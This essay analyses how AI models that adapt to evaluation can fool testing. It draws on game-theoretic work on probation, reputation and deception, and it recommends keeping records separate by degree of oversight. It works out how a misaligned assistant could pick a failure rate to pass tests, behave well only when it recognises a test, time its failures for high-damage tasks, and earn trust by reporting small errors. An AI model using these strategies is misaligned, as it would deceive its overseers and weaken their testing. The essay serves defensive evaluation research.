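A model adapts if its behaviour depends on how evaluators watch it or on what they do with the results. An evaluator who measures such a model's failure rate under one set of rules can't assume the rate will stay the same under another.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much this matters with a hypothetical company that has built a coding assistant. The company fears the assistant may be misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code if it could get away with it, and puts the chance of this at 50%. It will run 1,000 tests and release the assistant only if it never catches it writing insecure code.

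### What 1,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, at random, and an aligned one never does. The misaligned assistant would pass 1,000 tests in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If an evaluator starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, a clean result therefore cuts those odds to less than 1 in 20,000.

This reassurance depends almost entirely on the assumption that the failure rate is 1% in every task, whether or not the task is a test. If a misaligned assistant always writes secure code in tests, it is as certain to pass as an aligned one, so the odds stay at 1:1 no matter how many tests it passes.

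A small doubt about the assumption is enough to spoil the calculation. Let *q* be the probability that a misaligned assistant passes every test. Starting from even odds, the chance that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned is

*q* / (1 + *q*)

Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that a misaligned assistant would recognise the tests and behave well in all of them. Then *q* is about 1%, and so is the chance that the assistant is misaligned after a clean result. That is more than 200 times the original figure, and further tests of the same kind won't lower it. Kovařík and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 behaves differently when it recognises a test, and GPT-6 Astra may have done the same in AISI's simulations. This doesn't make either model misaligned, but it means evaluators can't treat *q* as negligible.

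Tests are much more useful if the assistant can't tell them from real work, because it then has to write insecure code at the same rate in both. Kovařík and colleagues consider the rate that is worst for the company, which is the one that leads to the most insecure code after release, allowing for the risk of failing a test. With *N* tests, and an assistant that gains nothing from behaving well after release, that rate is 1/(*N* + 1). For 1,000 tests it is about one in a thousand. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about 10 pieces of insecure code in 10,000 uses. The tests catch most misaligned assistants and limit the damage from the rest, but a clean result still leaves a 27% chance of misalignment.

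Pooling can backfire when a model adapts to the evaluator. Suppose the company gives its next assistant only 100 tests because its earlier ones all passed 1,000. If a misaligned assistant kept the failure rate that suited the longer test, it would write about 10 pieces of insecure code after release, as before. If it adapts to the shorter test, it raises its failure rate to 1 in 101. It then has a 37% chance of passing, the same as on the longer test at the lower rate, but if it passes, it writes about 99 pieces of insecure code after release.

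The result is very sensitive to what the assistant gains or loses by behaving well after release. If it loses even a tenth as much by behaving well as it gains by misbehaving, the same formula gives a failure rate of about 9%, and the assistant almost never passes. If it instead gains a tenth as much by behaving well as by misbehaving, it never misbehaves. The 37% is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate, because evaluators are unlikely to know which case applies.

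Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study the case where good behaviour is costly to a misaligned system. They prove that enough tests can screen out such systems almost perfectly, as long as the system can't tell whether a task is real and doesn't remember earlier ones. If it can always tell, the tests are worthless. Evaluators could instead vary the number of tests at random and let the system remember them, but this works only if they can commit in advance to a rule about when to release it.

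Chen and colleagues find that screening still works if the system gets only partial clues about whether a task is real. But Kovařík and colleagues warn that if real tasks often contain something that could never appear in a test, adding more tests may not help at all. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore do better to make the existing tests more realistic than to write new ones.

### The employee on probation

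Past behaviour can also mislead when how an AI model is treated in use depends on how it did in tests. This can happen in Jehiel's model of employees on probation, where some employees, unlike the AI models in the oversight example, try to influence what the employer believes about them.

An employer lets a new employee work unsupervised for a probation period. She then chooses between discretion, which lets the employee keep deciding how hard to work, and control, which costs money but ensures the work gets done. All employees would rather slack, but patient ones will work now if it earns them freedom later. Impatient ones think only about the present.

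The employer can't see which type she has hired. She has a record of each type's average effort in past jobs, measured over the whole job, including probation. As in any analogy-based expectation equilibrium, the averages are correct, and she expects each type to work at its average rate all the time because she doesn't know that effort depends on control.

As an invented example, suppose that probation lasts 10 weeks and the rest of the job 90. A week of full work is worth $100 to the employer, control costs $30 a week, and half of employees are patient. This is one steady state:

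| | Impatient employee | Patient employee |
|---|---|---|
| Work during probation | 0 of 10 weeks | 5 of 10 weeks |
| What the employer concludes | Almost certainly patient | 96% likely to be impatient |
| Her decision | Control | Discretion |
| Work after probation | 90 of 90 weeks | 0 of 90 weeks |
| Average in the record | 90% | 5% |

Impatient employees have excellent records because past employers controlled them. The employer takes these records as evidence of their character, so she wants to give discretion to anyone who seems impatient.

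Suppose a new employee works for 5 of the 10 weeks. If each type worked at its average rate every week, patient employees would produce this pattern much less often than impatient ones. The ratio is

(0.05⁵ × 0.95⁵) / (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.04

so the employer lowers the chance that the employee is patient from 50% to 4%. She expects about $87 of work a week with discretion and $70 a week, after costs, with control. She chooses discretion and gets nothing.

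An employee who slacks through all 10 weeks looks patient to the evaluator, because patient employees in the record worked only 5% of the time. She controls this employee, who then works every week. Her belief moved the wrong way in both cases. If she understood how each type behaves, the evidence would on average bring her closer to the truth.

Patient employees work just enough to get discretion. If this one had worked for 4 weeks instead of 5, the employer would have put the chance that the employee was patient at 88% and chosen control. Jehiel finds that when probation is long and the rest of the job is much longer, patient employees have to work for about half of probation, no matter how common they are.

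A fully informed employer always chooses control because she knows that both types slack when they have discretion. Their behaviour during probation does not affect her decision, so neither type has a reason to work during it, but she earns $6,300 from each employee over the following 90 weeks. The uninformed employer earns only $500 from a patient employee.

### When careful evaluators mislead careless ones

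Informed employers can help or harm uninformed ones. If only a few employers are informed, they raise patient employees' average by controlling some of those employees. A patient employee then has to work harder during probation to pass for an impatient one, which benefits the uninformed employers.

If informed employers are very common, they have the opposite effect. Suppose they make up 95% of employers in the example. Patient employees then have so little chance of getting discretion through hard work that they stop trying during probation. Both types of employee work only under control, and nearly all employers control them, so the record shows them working about 86% of the time. An uninformed employer therefore expects $86 a week from discretion and gives it to everybody, but gets nothing.

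Something similar could happen if most companies using an AI model monitored it closely and published their results together. The combined record would be excellent, and a company that wanted to save on monitoring could cite it as a reason to stop. Its case would seem stronger the more closely the other companies monitored the model.

Jehiel's model has a second steady state, in which both types of employee behave alike and the employer chooses at random between control and discretion, much like the evaluator in the oversight example. But this steady state no longer holds if a few employees work hard after probation whatever the employer does, because patient employees then gain by imitating them. In the theory, a record that doesn't separate cases with control from cases without it makes the worse situation possible for evaluators, but not inevitable.

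### Signs that fail when they matter

Some signs, such as good behaviour during probation, can lose their value when somebody relies on them. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, define deception as choosing actions that lead others to a false conclusion in order to benefit from it. Their example is the belief that people who look you in the eye are honest.

Suppose half of people are honest and always make eye contact. The other half are manipulative and make it only when they want something, which is in 10% of their encounters. A listener who knows how often each type makes eye contact overall will think that someone who does so is honest with probability

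0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

But in the encounters where the other person wants something, everyone makes eye contact, so the correct figure is still 50%. If those encounters were only 1% of the total, the listener would be 99% confident. The rarer these important encounters are, the more misleading the sign is in them.

An evaluator might notice that trustworthy models usually write careful accounts of their work, and so treat a careful account as a sign of trustworthiness. That rule would be reasonable on average, but it would fail for a model that writes carefully only when somebody is about to grade it.

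*A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) applies the idea to bargaining. In its example, which Jehiel recounts, the seller of a house admits to small problems with the heating. The buyer takes this as a sign of honesty and is readier to believe the seller's next claim, that someone else is interested in the house. Similarly, if a model openly reports minor errors, an evaluator could give too much credit to its account of something more serious. In Ettinger and Jehiel's Paris experiment, too, the senders who earned the most told the truth until it mattered most.

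Economists usually explain reputation by the value of commitment, meaning that a firm gains from convincing others that it will always behave in a certain way. Ettinger and Jehiel show that reputation can benefit a player even in a game where commitment has no value because one player's gain is always the other's loss. In their two-round example, a player can expect about 7.8 points against a fully rational opponent, while a strategic player gets 12 against an opponent who knows only averages.

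The strategic player opens with the same move as a more predictable type, then switches. Both types always open this way, so the first move gives no information about which type is playing. But the opponent knows only that, overall, the predictable type makes this move all the time and the strategic type makes it half the time. After seeing it, the opponent raises the estimated probability of facing the predictable type from a half to two-thirds, and prepares for the wrong second move.

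### Reputations that more data won't correct

Those examples are short, and a longer record might expose the deception. Jehiel and Samuelson (2012), in *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*, consider a player who faces a new opponent in each of many rounds. Each opponent sees everything the player has done so far and knows how each type of player behaved on average in earlier games, but assumes that each type behaves the same way from round to round.

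Jehiel and Samuelson's 2011 working paper includes the example of a firm that chooses between high and low quality. Customers think it may be one that nearly always supplies high quality. In the steady state, the firm first takes advantage of their trust by supplying low quality for a while, then supplies high quality just often enough to stop them from switching to a cheaper product.

Another example shows why timing matters as well as the average. A tax office can audit or not, and taxpayers can cheat or be honest. Auditing 80% of the time leaves taxpayers indifferent between the two. The office audits at about that rate, but it can work out when its recent record will make taxpayers expect leniency and cheat, and it audits them then. Taxpayers estimate the average audit rate correctly but still get caught every time they cheat. The office earns close to 4 points a round, but it could earn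 only 3.2 against taxpayers who understood its strategy.

In AI evaluation, the roles would be reversed, with the model choosing when to act and the evaluator knowing only the average. A reported failure rate of 0.1% could be accurate even if all the failures came in the tasks where they did the most damage. The evaluator couldn't detect this from the rate alone, however many tasks it covered.

More data doesn't necessarily help the newcomers either. In the usual theory of reputation, they eventually learn which type they face. Jehiel and Samuelson show that newcomers who assume constant behaviour may never learn this, even with an unlimited record, because they fit the wrong theory to it. The problem shrinks as the chance of the relationship ending in any given round approaches zero.

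Coarse records can also do good, so an evaluator who pools does not always invite exploitation. In *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) study the repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. They find conditions under which players with incomplete records and few analogy classes cooperate because of their mistaken theories of each other.

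### How much of this applies to AI?

A patient employee works hard during probation to enjoy freedom later, but an AI model need not have any such lasting aim. Evaluators usually test one copy of a model and release others, and the tested copy gains from the others' freedom only if they all share an aim. A model whose copies share no aim might behave inconsistently, but it would have no reason to wait until after release to misbehave.

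However, a system can behave as if it had such an aim without having one. Kovařík and colleagues point to Volkswagen cars that engineers had programmed to detect emissions tests and temporarily reduce pollution. In another of their examples, nobody intended the result. Researchers evolving digital organisms checked them at particular times and removed those that reproduced too fast. The surviving organisms reproduced slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time.

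Developers also train a model to do well on certain measures and keep the versions that pass their tests. If some versions happen to behave well only in tests, this process can favour them even though no model planned anything. An evaluator who is sure that current models don't scheme should therefore still check whether a model behaves differently in tests and in actual use.

In the probation model, impatient employees don't adapt during probation to impress anyone. They look good in the record because employers control whoever performs badly. Similarly, if AI companies put their tightest restrictions on the models that do worst in tests, those models may later have fewer incidents than the others. Someone who looked only at incidents would conclude that bad test results predict safe models.

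Evaluators have several advantages over employers. They can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, without the model remembering earlier runs. Chen and colleagues' result requires this, and no employer can do it with a person. If the developer cooperates, evaluators can also examine the model's training and check whether the developer rewarded good behaviour only where it could observe that behaviour. They can study the model's internal workings too, though Kovařík and colleagues caution that models could adapt to this inspection as they might to any other.

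Evaluators also lack information that Jehiel's employer has. The employer knows the average effort of patient and impatient employees separately, so somebody must have worked out which past employees were which. No one can sort past AI models into aligned and misaligned ones with much confidence. Evaluators would probably sort them by developer or by test results instead, and it isn't clear how much they would then make the employer's particular mistake. They would still make the simpler mistake of crediting a model with the effects of oversight.

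### Keeping records separate by degree of oversight

The employer in the probation example could avoid her mistake by splitting each type's record into controlled and uncontrolled weeks. Patient employees worked for 5 of their 100 uncontrolled weeks. Impatient ones worked for none of their 10 uncontrolled weeks and all of their 90 controlled ones. She would then expect at most about $5 a week from giving either type discretion, and would choose control. Patient employees could no longer gain by seeming impatient, because her decision wouldn't depend on which type she thought they were.

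Evaluators could never collect enough data to keep a separate record for every situation. But in this example they only need to divide the record once, by control, because that is what changes the employees' behaviour.

An evaluator of AI models could record for each episode whether anyone was monitoring the model, whether they could block its actions, and whether the episode was a test. Tests normally belong with the supervised episodes, even if the model's actions were unrestricted, because somebody was watching and the model may be able to tell. Suppose a model passes 1,000 unrestricted tests, then misbehaves in 20 of its first 100 unsupervised tasks in real use. Combining the two gives a failure rate of 1.8%, but the relevant rate for unsupervised use is 20%.

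Separate rates can still mislead if people use more oversight for riskier tasks. A model might then fail more often with oversight than without it because the supervised tasks were harder. Evaluators can avoid this by taking tasks where a failure would do little harm, randomly choosing some to run with less oversight, and reading the full logs afterwards. They should also keep the old models' results in the same categories, so that they compare a new model's unsupervised behaviour only with its predecessors' unsupervised behaviour.

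Some categories will have no episodes, particularly those for dangerous tasks that nobody would let a model do unsupervised. Filling these gaps with the overall average would repeat the employer's mistake. An evaluator with 10,000 clean episodes under oversight and no unsupervised episodes should record the unsupervised failure rate as unknown and keep the oversight.
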